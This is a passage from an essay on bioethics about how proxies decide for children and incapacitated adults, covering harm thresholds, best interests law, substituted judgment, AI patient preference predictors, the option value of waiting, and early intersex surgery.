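5. The treatment does not itself carry a significant risk of serious harm, and its balance of benefit over burden is much better than that of the parents' choice.
6. No option that the parents would find more acceptable, and that intrudes less on their authority, would also prevent serious harm.
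7. The state would do the same in all similar cases, whatever the parents' reasons.
8. Most parents would agree that stepping in was reasonable.

Insulin for a diabetic child easily meets the conditions, but chemotherapy for Colin Newmark did not. He was a small boy in Delaware with an aggressive lymphoma, and his Christian Scientist parents refused the treatment. It offered him less than a 40 per cent chance of survival, but he would die without it. The state's Supreme Court sided with the parents because the treatment was itself so dangerous, in effect finding that it failed the fifth condition. Diekema accepts that one could dispute how the court weighed the risks and benefits.

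The conditions suit emergencies better than cases where the chance to prevent harm passes gradually. A deaf toddler whose parents refuse an implant faces no sudden injury, but the best time to act will be over in a year or two. Diekema's wording leaves unclear whether "imminent" refers to the harm or to the last moment for preventing it. For an irreversible choice, the first reading means the state should keep negotiating while the opportunity disappears, and the second means it may have to act now.

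The threshold also offers little protection against parents who want to take an option away from their child. If Ines's parents both wanted surgery, the physical risk would be far too small to justify stopping them, unless losing the choice were itself a serious harm. Diekema cites the paediatrician Lainie Ross, who would let parents trade one child's interests against the family's as long as every child gets what she needs to become an autonomous adult. Ines would get what she needs whether or not her sixth finger was removed.

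In Melbourne, the clinical ethicist Lynn Gillam and colleagues developed a related test from hospital practice. At the Royal Children's Hospital, about 22 per cent of more than 180 ethics consultations involved parents who disagreed with the doctors' recommendation. Their "zone of parental discretion" covers parents' decisions that may not be the best but are good enough to stand. According to the University of Melbourne, doctors establish what the parents want, how that would affect the child and whether it would probably cause significant harm. They then ask how overriding the parents would affect the child, and whether that would be worse.

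The questions about overriding matter most when treatment depends on the parents' help. Bradfield uses them to argue that parents may refuse a cochlear implant even though refusing is probably not best for the child. An implant needs years of training and therapy, and a child whose parents resent the device may end up fluent in neither speech nor sign. In *Decision‐making at the borderline of viability* (Gillam, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2017), Gillam takes the same approach to a baby born at 24 weeks whose parents do not want intensive care. The fair comparison is between comfort care with the parents' support and intensive care against their wishes. Gillam concludes that the doctors are not sure enough that the parents' decision is bad enough to justify overriding it.

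Awkwardly, this gives stubborn parents more discretion than persuadable ones, because imposing a treatment does more harm the more bitterly parents oppose it. Gillam could reply that the child still has to live with those parents.

Archard and colleagues doubt that harm is a clearer test than best interests, because a harm is usually defined as a setback to someone's interests, so both tests need an account of what those interests are. Birchley looked at English cases on removing children from their homes, where the law already uses a harm threshold. In several of them, childless couples had paid for fertility treatment at African clinics, believed they were pregnant and came home with babies who were not genetically theirs. The couples cared for the babies very well, but one judge permanently removed a child, partly because the boy would grow up with a false story of a miraculous birth.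 In two other cases, according to press reports, the couples kept the baby.

Still, people who disagree about the best upbringing often agree on what a terrible one looks like, which is a reason to use harm as the test for state intervention. Birchley replies that nobody needs a test for the obvious cases. *The Effects of Introducing a Harm Threshold for Medical Treatment Decisions* compares English, Dutch and German case law and concludes that English courts would reach much the same outcomes under a harm test. Outcomes could differ if the threshold decided which disputes could reach a court. Doctors might then be unable to bring the case of a child on life support who can no longer suffer, because continuing treatment would not count as harming her.

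### What the law requires

Under Article 3 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989), the child's best interests "shall be a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children by courts, welfare bodies, authorities and legislatures. The drafters debated a stronger word, "paramount", which would have put the child's interests above everything else. A primary consideration is among the most important, but others, such as another child's interests, can matter equally.

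Under the Children Act 1989, a child's welfare is an English court's paramount consideration when it decides a question about the child's upbringing. In 2017, the parents of Charlie Gard, a baby with a rare genetic disease, had found a doctor willing to try an experimental treatment and had raised the money from the public. *Selecting Treatment Options and Choosing Between them* recounts that their lawyers argued a court should overrule parents in such a case only to prevent significant harm. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument and applied the best-interests test, under which the parents' views are relevant but not decisive.

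For people over sixteen who lack capacity, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs most decisions in England and Wales. It lists what a decision-maker must consider when judging best interests, but does not define the term. One item is whether the person may regain capacity, so a patient with delirium who will probably be lucid on Monday has a strong claim that nobody should sell her flat on the Friday before. North East Lincolnshire Council's *What is 'best interests'?* explains that the decision-maker must speak to carers, relatives and friends who know the person well to learn the person's wishes and values.

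The principle of considering less restrictive options covers only those that would achieve the purpose "as effectively". Owen's daughter wants to sell his house to pay for a care home. If renting it out would cover the fees equally well, she must seriously consider that option, which would keep the house in his name. If the rent would cover only half the fees, the principle does not require her to accept worse care for him to keep the house. She must still decide what is best for him overall, taking into account his old remark about leaving in a coffin.

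### What an AI system would need to know

The encyclopedia's entry on children's rights lists four things that a fully informed decider would know: the options, the possible outcomes of each, the probability of each outcome, and the value of each outcome. An AI system could help a great deal with the first three. It could find a buyer who will wait a month for Owen's house, or estimate from medical records how many people with an extra finger later have it removed.

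Such estimates could help decide whether doctors treat a premature baby. In his article with Gillam, Dominic Wilkinson describes two imaginary babies born at just over 24 weeks: Mary, a well-grown girl, and Mark, a boy with restricted growth. An American online calculator gives a 33 per cent chance of death or profound impairment for Mary and 71 per cent for Mark. Wilkinson proposes that doctors should normally treat when the chance of a poor outcome is below 50 per cent, follow the parents' wishes when it is between 50 and 90 per cent, and normally not treat when it is above 90 per cent.

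Better data would improve the 33 and the 71, but it could not determine where to put the 50 and the 90. The estimate itself also contains a value judgement, because "poor outcome" counts death and profound disability together. Anyone who thinks a profoundly disabled life is much better than none would want separate figures for each. A system that displayed one percentage and a recommendation would hide this choice from the parents.

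A builder therefore needs an account of what makes a life go well, and the standard does not supply one. Baines (2015), in *Making Medical Decisions for Children*, discusses the main theories. If only pleasure and suffering count, Owen should go wherever he will be calmest. If getting what one wants counts, his wish to stay in the house matters even on days when he does not recognise it. If some things, such as safety and company, are good for people whatever they feel or want, the care home may again be the better choice. Baines argues that these theories were developed around adults who can endorse their own good, and that they fit small children badly. Baines proposes looking instead at children's health, experience, and development and achievement, and having parents and clinicians reach a reasoned agreement in which neither side has the final say.

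An AI adviser could take part in such a discussion if it showed the weight it gives each consideration and let the family dispute those weights. Birchley similarly wants human decision-makers to name the values behind a judgement of best interests so that others can challenge them. This is easier with software in one respect, because its builders can publish the weights, while a judge's are mostly unwritten.

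Wrong weights also do more damage in software. An agent that runs a disabled child's care might make hundreds of choices that are each good enough. *What's in It for the Kid?* (2026) warns that one suboptimal decision may have no measurable effect while many together do, so the agent would need to track the combined effect of its choices as well as check each one. A single system would also replace a range of human opinions. In a survey that Wilkinson cites, 94 per cent of Australian neonatologists would withhold resuscitation at 24 weeks if the parents asked, and 6 per cent appeared willing to overrule them. If every hospital used the same adviser, a baby's treatment would no longer depend on which doctor was on duty, but a family who disagreed with the adviser's values could not get a different answer at another hospital. Wilkinson's middle band leaves such families some choice, though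 how much depends on who sets the band's limits.

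## The view that the person's own values should decide

A family that rejects an AI hospital adviser's idea of a good life might ask it to use the patient's idea instead. This is the aim of substituted judgment, under which an option is worth keeping only if the patient would have wanted it kept. Owen's house may be a bad place for him to live now, but his daughter might still have to keep it because he would have insisted.

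### A guess and a principle

Wilkinson and colleagues split substituted judgment into the counterfactual question of what the patient would decide in the present circumstances if he had capacity, and the moral claim that the proxy ought to make that decision. Someone can answer the question and still reject the claim. Owen's daughter, for example, may be certain that her father would refuse to sell, but think that his comfort matters more.

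Owen would not need a care home if he had full capacity, so it is no use asking what he would do if he were well. His daughter has to imagine him judging his actual circumstances, including his dementia, with the abilities and values he used to have.

The moral claim rests on respect for autonomy. Doctors must follow a competent patient's decision even when they think it unwise, and defenders of substituted judgment see no reason why losing capacity should subject her to other people's values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the orthodox view therefore ranks the standards. A proxy first follows the patient's advance directive, her instructions for a time when she cannot decide. If she left none, the proxy infers what she would have decided from what she said and did, and turns to best interests only when there is too little evidence.

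A newborn has no values yet for a proxy to reconstruct. To ask what she would choose if she had capacity, the proxy has to imagine her with an adult mind and supply her values, which will determine the answer.

Older children are a less clear case. A six-year-old girl who cannot understand a treatment may care a great deal about dancing, and a proxy who takes this into account is doing something close to substituted judgment. But she has never been autonomous, so the proxy is serving her interests and may overrule her attachment to dancing if following it would ruin everything else she cares about. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly say that predictions of what a child will want as an adult can inform a judgment of her best interests, but cannot replace a decision she once had the authority to make.

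### When earlier values and present wishes conflict

Courts first developed substituted judgment for patients who had permanently lost consciousness and so had no present wishes. People with dementia often have present wishes that conflict with their earlier values. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the earlier values should still take priority.

In the encyclopedia's account, Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying oneself and avoiding boredom, from critical interests, which are interests in the things one cares about actually happening. Experiential interests lapse, so buying a grown woman the dolls she loved at five does her no good. But a sailor who loved his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, and it makes sense to look after it for his sake even when he is dead. Similarly, the encyclopedia's hypothetical woman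 who prized her intellect still has a critical interest in avoiding dementia, even though she now has dementia and enjoys gardening. She formed that interest while she was autonomous, so for Dworkin it outranks her present pleasures.

Dworkin would let a person's earlier values decide only when the person has lost the general ability to act from conviction or a sense of self. Failing a test of capacity is not enough, because a man who can no longer follow the terms of a mortgage may still run his day according to his own values.

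The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser had already criticized this way of thinking in 1986. Dresser argued that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future, so the proxy should attend to the interests the patient has now. The example of the sailor's boat partly answers this argument, because it suggests that an interest can outlast the person's awareness of it. But maintaining the boat takes nothing from the dead sailor, whereas following the earlier wish of the woman in the garden may end her life. The example makes it plausible that old critical interests count, but it does not show that they outweigh present ones.

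*Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* challenges even the weaker point, arguing that respecting autonomy means honouring only the desires a person still has. A patient under anaesthetic still has her desires, but a patient with severe dementia may have lost hers permanently.

Dresser also raised the possibility that dementia changes someone's psychology so much that the earlier person no longer exists, in which case the earlier person's instructions should not govern the life of the present one. But if the man in Owen's kitchen is not the man who bought the house, it is also hard to explain why the proceeds of its sale should pay for his care.

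Agnieszka Jaworska's 1999 reply accepts more of Dworkin's argument. She points out that acting from conviction requires both having values and working out how to carry them out, and that Alzheimer's disease often destroys these abilities at different times. A woman in the middle stages may still care about her family, or think it good to help other people, while her memory is too poor for her to plan a visit. Dworkin would give authority to her earlier self, whereas Jaworska would let her present values govern and have a proxy carry them out. Jaworska's view seems better, since people with full capacity also depend on others to carry out what they value.

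Much then depends on what Owen means when he asks to go home. If he still cares about living among his own things, that should weigh more than anything he said at sixty. If he is only frightened, his daughter should comfort him, but she can learn little about the sale from his request. She would have to spend time with him to find out which it is, because she could not learn that from any archive of his old messages.

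### What hypothetical consent can justify

Even if we know what a person would have agreed to, they did not actually agree to it, so it is puzzling why their hypothetical consent should matter. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares it to hypothetical water, which does nothing for a thirsty person. Hypothetical consent can also seem redundant. Suppose an unconscious woman needs a blood transfusion and would consent because she wants to live. Her wish to live seems reason enough to treat her, so it is unclear what her hypothetical consent adds.

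Enoch answers the charge of redundancy by arguing that people consent for many different reasons. The woman might agree out of love for her family, fear of death or blind obedience to doctors, and the doctor does not need to know which. The transfusion may be permissible simply because she would have agreed to it.

Enoch then compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a blood transfusion if they were awake. One is a Christian Scientist woman who, in the example, rejects transfusions on religious grounds. The other is a man who is terrified of needles and sees his terror as something to overcome. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the man, but that treating the woman is at least more troubling, even if survival would be equally good for both, because her refusal expresses a commitment close to the core of who she is.

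Enoch therefore distinguishes two concerns that are both called autonomy: nonalienation, which is living in accordance with one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty, which is having the last word. A daughter who refuses to pass her father the salt for the sake of his health threatens none of his deep commitments, but she takes away a decision that is his to make. Hypothetical consent can protect someone from alienation, but it cannot give him sovereignty, because that requires him to actually make the decision.

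So if Owen's daughter judges correctly that he would have agreed to the sale, she has a good reason to think she is not betraying him, but the sale is still her decision. His remark about the coffin deserves great weight if he had built his life around that house, and much less if it was a joke or came from a dread of care homes that he would have been glad to lose. And Owen, unlike Enoch's unconscious patients, can object. If he refuses to get into the car on moving day, she cannot truthfully tell him that he decided to move.

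### The best interpretation of will and preferences

Disability-rights law gives more weight to a person's present wishes. Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) guarantees disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and make legally recognised decisions, which is different from the mental ability to decide. States must provide the support people need to exercise their legal capacity, and safeguards must respect the person's "rights, will and preferences".

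The committee that monitors the treaty went further in its first General Comment, in 2014. It concluded that states must not remove people's legal capacity because they decide badly or cannot decide alone. If nobody can establish what a person wants, even after significant efforts, the committee said that decisions must follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of a judgment of best interests. The committee's comments do not bind states. When they ratified the treaty, Canada and Australia both declared that they understood it to permit substitute decisions in some circumstances.

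Interpreting someone's will differs from substituted judgment because it does not require imagining the person with abilities they lack. The interpreter starts from Owen as he is, including his gestures, his habits and what people close to him make of them. Owen asks to go home when he is already in his own kitchen, so the house evidently does not give him what he is asking for. A good interpreter would look for what might, rather than take the request literally as a reason to keep the house. This approach helps less when his wishes conflict, for example if he wants both to stay put and never to be alone at night. It helps least with a newborn, who has expressed almost nothing to interpret.

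### Predicting the choice by computer

Relatives frequently misjudge what a patient would want, and many find the responsibility distressing. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) proposed using a computer program to predict a patient's wishes from what similar people want. In their example, a seventy-year-old Native American man with a doctorate and severe Alzheimer's disease develops pneumonia. His doctor enters these facts, and the program estimates how likely he is to want antibiotics. The version they tested, however, ignored personal characteristics. It predicted that any patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 per cent chance that they could reason, remember and communicate afterwards. It still did about as well as relatives on the scenarios they compared.

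Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal in 2014. As Funer and Hempeler describe it, a large survey would record people's demographic details, health, attitudes and experiences, and the treatment they would want in various hypothetical illnesses. The output would be the probability that a particular patient would want a given treatment. Relatives and doctors would still decide, using the prediction as an aid or a default.

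A population-based predictor will be wrong about people who are unlike their peers. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, describe S, a woman of twenty-six in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A survey might show that most young women like her would refuse it, while her own records suggest that she would accept. They propose fine-tuning a language model on those records, which means training a general model further on a smaller collection of text so that its answers come to reflect that collection. The collection might include:

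- her emails, social media posts and past treatment decisions
- answers she gave, while well, to questions about hypothetical treatments
- her choices in experiments, perhaps in the form of a phone game, that make people trade one value against another
- what her relatives and friends report about her after she loses capacity

Engineers could give S's medical records more influence than her shopping history by training the model on them more times. The predictor would estimate which treatment she would want, how she would want others to decide for her, and how certain and strong those preferences are. Whoever has legal authority would then make the decision. Ideally, S would have agreed to this in advance. If she had not, her relatives might consent for her, or the hospital might use only public material or go without a predictor. Earp and colleagues take no position on which of these is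 right.

They had not finished a prototype by April 2026, when they published *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a long reply to their critics. Another team had built a related system with different machine-learning methods and reported that it performed about as well as human proxies.

### A right answer without the person's reasons

Suppose the program correctly predicts that the man with pneumonia would refuse antibiotics, because 90 per cent of educated men of his age and ancestry would. His ancestry may have nothing to do with why he would refuse. Critics of the population-based predictor argue that respecting a patient means deciding on grounds he would recognise as his own, and that a prediction based on his demographic group does not do this, even if it happens to be right.

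Personal records partly meet the objection, since they contain things the patient said and did. Earp and colleagues add that critics ask more of software than of relatives. A family can respect a grandfather's stated wish to have treatment withdrawn if he is ever in a coma with less than a 25 per cent chance of recovering his faculties, even if they don't know why he chose that figure.

This reply is hard to reconcile with another claim in the same article. Earp and colleagues say the system should predict what fits a patient's fundamental commitments rather than what she would actually choose, so a morbid fear of needles would not count as a reason to withhold an intravenous drug. That is Enoch's distinction, and it makes the patient's reasons matter again. A system that predicts only that a patient would refuse blood cannot distinguish the Christian Scientist from the man with the phobia.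 Earp and colleagues do suggest that the model could cite evidence, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live unable to communicate. That would help if people could check that the email exists and that the prediction depended on it.

The bioethicist Marco Annoni argues that even a perfect prediction involves no act of self-determination by the patient. This is true, and Earp and colleagues agree that autonomy involves more than predicting the preference correctly. But his point is no reason to prefer a relative's guess to a computer's. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German physicians, notes that anyone who understands autonomy as sovereignty should find human proxies just as futile.

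### Unnecessary or unhelpful

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that the personalised predictor fails whether or not the person's records contain relevant evidence. Suppose Alice is unconscious after a car crash and will be completely paralysed if she survives on life support. If she messaged a close friend a month earlier saying she could imagine nothing worse than such paralysis, the predictor may correctly report that she would refuse life support, but her family would learn more from the message itself, with its date and the conversation around it. If her records contain nothing relevant, the model still produces an answer from patterns in its general training data, and nobody can tell from the answer that this has happened.

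Mixed evidence about a person's values may be worse. Alice might have repeated her church's opposition to withdrawing treatment for years and only recently confided her doubts to a friend. A model that relies on how often she expressed each view would probably attribute the older one to her.

Marchegiani would replace the predictor with a Patient Preference Retriever. It would search the records for passages close in meaning to the family's question and show them word for word, with dates and links, sorted into those for and against treatment. Relatives and doctors would then weigh the passages. The search could invade privacy, since looking for views on life support might turn up an affair or a friend's secrets. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could read the results first.

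A system that retrieves evidence of a person's values must still interpret it, as the article's sample output shows. The output lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence against life support, although many donors want every chance to live. It also lists "My faith is a big part of who I am" as evidence for treatment, although that depends on the faith.

The dilemma also leaves out a common kind of evidence. A man may never have mentioned ventilators, yet have turned down painkillers after two operations, left a secure job to work outdoors and complained for years about depending on lifts from his son. None of these facts is decisive, but together they may suggest a good deal, and Earp and colleagues hope that a model could infer the underlying pattern, though this needs to be tested. They also treat the danger that a model will fall back on its general training as a technical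 problem for experiments to resolve. Until that problem is resolved, a retriever has the advantage that relatives can see when it has found nothing.

### What happens to relatives

A grieving family may find it hard to argue with a numerical prediction. Critics fear that relatives who disagree with the predictor will have to prove their case, and that power will shift from families to doctors. Earp and colleagues reply that families already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors, and that a conflicting prediction might reveal that a relative is really thinking about money or his own grief. They would leave the final decision to humans and let families ignore the system, unless the patient was known to have wanted it used.

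Patients seem less protective of their relatives' role than the critics are. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9 per cent would want a predictor used if a car accident left them unable to decide. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced proxies also liked the idea, but a recurring theme was that proxies should determine how decisions are made. The other five would not use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. In effect, they rejected the moral claim behind substituted judgment, so a more accurate prediction would not change their minds.

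Making predictions optional protects relatives, but a proxy who can discard every unwelcome prediction may gain little from having one. The patient has the best claim to settle this. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested asking people to state in their advance directives whether they would rather rely on a chosen proxy or on the computer. If someone chooses her sister, knowing that her sister may guess wrong, a more accurate prediction does not override that decision about her own life.

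### Asking people while they can answer

Funer and Hempeler would put at least as much effort into helping people complete directives as into predicting what they would have said. A directive is better evidence than a prediction, and signing one is also a decision, much like signing a will. Funer and Hempeler quote Buchanan and Brock, who call directives "performative, not merely evidentiary." In Enoch's terms, a directive, unlike a prediction, can carry some of the person's sovereignty forward.

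Earp and colleagues answer that decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to write directives, and they cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning changed medical decisions at the end of life. The two approaches can be combined. Other writers have suggested that a predictor could draft a directive while the person still has capacity, and she could then correct and approve it. The directive would then be her decision rather than a prediction, provided she read the draft. People accept pre-filled forms without much thought, so a careful design might leave the most serious questions blank and require her to answer them.

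The same applies outside hospitals. Owen was well when he gave an AI agent control of his property, and the agent could have asked him then whether it could ever sell the house, and on what conditions. His answer would have had more authority than anything people can now infer from a remark about a coffin.

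## The view that irreversible choices should wait

On this view, adults ought to put off an irreversible choice until the person is able to make it, whenever the choice can safely wait that long. Ines is four and cannot be asked yet, unlike Owen, whose AI agent could have asked him about the house while he was well. Her surgeon could leave the extra finger alone until she is sixteen and then ask her.

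Feinberg would often give the same advice, but the two views would lead to different advice if a machine could predict the person's wishes perfectly. Waiting would then reveal nothing new, but Feinberg would still leave the choice to her because he thought it was already hers.

### What the chance to learn is worth

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of waiting in 1974, as did Claude Henry. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) recounts Arrow and Fisher's example of a virgin redwood forest that officials could either keep for recreation or open to loggers. If officials keep the forest for now, they can still allow logging later, but they cannot restore it once it has been cut down. Arrow and Fisher argued that if officials cannot yet tell what the forest is worth, it makes sense to pay something to wait until they can.

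Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the argument in two periods. The owner of some wild land can develop it now, or keep it wild and decide again later. Developing now brings an extra benefit *b* in the first period. Later the land will be worth *D* if developed and *P* if still wild, but nobody knows those values yet. Writing E for the average over everything that might turn out to be true, the owner can expect:

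- *b* + E[*D*] from developing now
- max(E[*P*], E[*D*]) from keeping the land wild and learning nothing, since he will later pick whichever looks better on average
- E[max(*P*, *D*)] from keeping it wild and learning the true values before he picks

The option value is the difference between picking with knowledge and picking without it:

OV = E[max(*P*, *D*)] − max(E[*P*], E[*D*])

This is never negative, because an owner who learns the values can always do what he would have done without knowing them. Even if development has the higher average, he should go ahead now only if *b* is greater than OV.

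Fisher and Hanemann give the partly hypothetical example of a remote tract in Mexico where a wild relative of corn grows. Breeders might turn the plant into a crop that comes up every year without replanting, and Fisher and Hanemann assume a one-in-four chance that preservation yields any benefit. The average future benefit is $3.111 billion from development and $0.763 billion from preservation. The option value is still $0.328 billion, so developing now makes sense only if its first-period benefit is at least that much greater than the benefit of leaving the land alone.

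Option value differs from caution, which means accepting a worse average result in return for less risk. Fisher and Hanemann's result holds even for someone who cares only about the average. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, likewise says investors should go ahead only when the loss from deferring exceeds the expected value of waiting for information. Ines's parents could apply this rule year by year. At nine, she may be able to give them useful information, such as whether the staring bothers her, long before she can consent to surgery.

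### Four policies compared

Suppose a proxy has to choose A or B for a child. The choice is worth 10 if it matches the values she will eventually have and 0 if it does not, and there is a 60 per cent chance that A will match. The proxy has four policies to choose from:

- Choose A now. This is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.
- Wait and let her choose. She will choose correctly, but the delay costs 2, which leaves 10 − 2 = 8.
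- Follow a preference predictor that is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever answer is true. This is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.
- Try A, and switch to B if A turns out to be wrong, at a cost of 3. This is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8.

Choosing without knowing her values yields 6 and choosing with that knowledge yields 10, so the option value is 4, twice the loss from delay. The predictor must be right 80 per cent of the time to match waiting, and only tests can show whether a real one is that accurate. If it is right less than 60 per cent of the time, the proxy would do better to ignore it and choose A.

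The trial does best, but it is possible only when someone can undo the option being tried. Owen could spend a month in the care home before his daughter sells his house, but a patient can't try out having a finger removed, because the surgery is permanent.

The ranking changes with the cost of waiting:

| Cost of waiting | Value of waiting | Best of all four | Best if no trial is possible | Best if there is no predictor either |
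|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 1.5 | 8.5 | Try A | Wait | Wait |
| 3 | 7 | Try A | Follow the predictor | Wait |
| 5 | 5 | Try A | Follow the predictor | Choose A now |

Waiting is better than the trial if the loss from waiting is less than 1.2, better than the predictor if it is less than 2, and better than choosing A immediately if it is less than 4.

A proxy can also use the predictor to decide whether to wait. Suppose again that waiting lowers the value of the outcome by 2. If the predictor predicts A, there is an 86 per cent chance that A is right, so choosing A at once is worth about 8.6. If it predicts B, there is only a 73 per cent chance that B is right, because B was less likely to begin with, so waiting is better. Acting on A but waiting on B is worth about 8.3 overall, more than either always waiting or always following the predictor.

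None of these figures includes any value for letting her make the choice herself, which Enoch called sovereignty. If that is worth 1 on the same scale, the value of waiting rises to 9, and the predictor has to be right 90 per cent of the time to match it. If it is worth 2, even a perfect predictor can only match waiting.

### When waiting stops making sense

The case for waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) separates the value of learning from the value of being able to act later. In the example, a proxy who waits and learns nothing can still choose A at the end, which is worth 6 − 2 = 4. Learning adds another 4. Without it, the proxy has made the same guess later and lost value by delaying. Owen's daughter may need a few weeks to find out what he means when he asks to go home. After that, she is unlikely to learn more in another year,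 and his dementia may make him harder to understand.

Sometimes people learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann assume that a landowner will learn what the land is worth whether or not he develops it. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that when only an irreversible commitment produces new information, there may be no reason to wait. Charlier's example is the release of genetically modified organisms.

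The case for waiting also requires that both options stay open. If A is available only today, a proxy who waits is left with B, which is worth 4 − 2 = 2. Cochlear implants are close to this case because they work best in the first years of life. Sunstein makes the same point about climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions is hard to recover, but warming is also hard to reverse.

Finally, the delay must do little harm. A baby with a blocked urethra needs surgery now, whatever she might think of it later. The difficult cases are those where people disagree about whether the delay does any harm.

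### Early surgery on sex characteristics

Some children have chromosomes, hormones or anatomy that do not fit the typical definitions of male or female. Doctors call these differences or disorders of sex development, and many people who have them call themselves intersex. One of the most common causes in girls is congenital adrenal hyperplasia (CAH), in which the adrenal glands produce too much androgen before birth. *Perception of women with classic congenital adrenal hyperplasia and their parents* (Tschaidse, Sappl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classic form affects about one girl in every 7,000 to 9,000. An affected girl's genitals may look slightly unusual or completely male. Surgeons have commonly reduced the clitoris and constructed a vaginal opening in the first years of the girl's life. In boys with hypospadias, where the urethra opens on the underside of the penis, surgeons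 move the opening to the tip.

The case for deferral is that a child can have the operation later but cannot get back tissue that has been removed. The reasons for hurrying are also often missing. *Perspectives on conducting "sex-normalising" intersex surgeries conducted in infancy* (Muschialli, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 71 studies of elective operations on children under ten and found that 62 per cent gave no reason for the timing and 39 per cent gave no reason for operating. Appearance was among the outcomes measured most often, and surgeons or parents usually judged it. One surgical team defended early surgery partly by calling the birth a tragedy for the parents, but that justifies the operation by its benefit to the parents rather than to the child.

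Some adults who had these operations report poor sexual function and distress that nobody asked for their consent. In 2016, several United Nations committees and regional human-rights bodies jointly called on governments to prohibit unnecessary surgery without the child's informed consent. Tschaidse and colleagues surveyed 46 women in Munich with CAH who had undergone surgery, 25 of whom had needed more than one operation. All 24 who completed a questionnaire on sexual function scored in the range that indicates dysfunction, although most of those who rated their sexual quality of life called it good. The survey included no women with CAH who had not had surgery, so we can't tell from it how much of the dysfunction the surgery caused.

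The case against waiting rests mainly on what patients say. *Early Genital Surgery in Disorders/Differences of Sex Development* (Bennecke, Bernstein and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 459 people aged sixteen or over in six European countries. Of those with CAH, 66 per cent thought infancy or childhood was the right time for genital surgery, and only 12 per cent thought they would have been better off without any surgery in childhood or adolescence. In the Munich survey, 14 women wished their first operation had come earlier and one wished it had come later. About half of the women in that survey could not remember their operations. Supporters of early surgery add that infant tissue is more elastic and that an early operation may spare a child stigma.

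These answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because people tend to favour what happened to them. Among the women with CAH in Bennecke and colleagues' survey, 67 per cent of those who had undergone clitoral surgery thought it necessary for girls with an enlarged clitoris, compared with 40 per cent of those who had not. Having the surgery may have changed how they judge it. Only 36 per cent of those invited to the wider study took part, and the researchers recruited many of them through clinics, so patients who left medical care in anger are probably missing. In *Women's response regarding timing of genital surgery in congenital adrenal hyperplasia* (2024), nine of the ten women who had never had surgery had no opinion about when it should happen.

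Even at face value, a majority for early surgery would not settle the matter, because operating wrongly and delaying wrongly do different harm. A woman who wanted early surgery can still have it later, though she has lost some years, while a woman who would have refused it has no remedy once it is done. In the European survey, 66 per cent of people with CAH preferred an earlier age, and 23 per cent preferred adolescence, adulthood or whenever the patient decides. On those figures, waiting is better on average if operating wrongly is more than about three times as bad as delaying wrongly. Among people with a Y chromosome whose bodies had responded to androgens before birth, 60 per cent preferred an earlier age and 33 per cent a later one, so waiting is better if operating wrongly is at least twice as bad. Among those whose bodies had not responded, most preferred a later age, so waiting is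 better even if the two mistakes are equally bad.

This variation is a good reason to treat different diagnoses differently. Bennecke and colleagues oppose a general moratorium and would decide case by case, but they think the uncertainty justifies deliberately trying to persuade parents to postpone surgery.

### The law in Germany and Victoria

Germany passed a law in May 2021 that largely follows the deferral view. According to Tschaidse and colleagues, it bans operations on children too young to consent if the sole aim is to make their genitals look typically male or female. Parents of a child with a difference of sex development can consent to surgery that aligns the genitals with the assigned sex only if the child urgently needs it to prevent serious harm to life or health. Otherwise, the surgery must wait until the child can take part in the decision, unless the family court approves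 it.

Both sides complain about which children the law covers. In an interview published in *OII Germany* (Ellerton, 2026), Ulrike Klöppel of the intersex organisation of that name calls the law's protection far too narrow. It applies only to children whose diagnosis counts as a variation of sex development, so surgeons may still operate on other children, and doctors have widened and narrowed that category over the years. Many families affected by CAH object to being in the category. In Munich, 29 of the 46 women and 19 of the 22 parents thought the label did not suit the condition.

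In February 2026, Victoria became the first Australian state to ban unnecessary surgery on intersex children, according to *Victoria, Australia bans corrective surgeries on intersex infants* (Cook, 2026). The morality of any such ban depends mostly on which operations count as unnecessary. Muschialli and colleagues class an operation that lets a boy urinate standing up as elective, because it serves a social norm. Bennecke and colleagues point out that being unable to do so can cause a boy significant shame and humiliation.

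Medical practice can also change without a ban. The Endocrine Society, a professional body, advises doctors to tell parents of girls with CAH that delaying surgery is an option. *Recommendations for 46,XX Congenital Adrenal Hyperplasia Across Two Decades* reports three rounds of a survey of North American clinicians. The share who recommended late surgery or none rose from 29 to 56 per cent for a mild-to-moderate case, and from 13 to 40 per cent for a severe case in a child raised as a girl. Support for early vaginoplasty, the construction of a vagina, did not change significantly.

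### Why "wait" is not a neutral default

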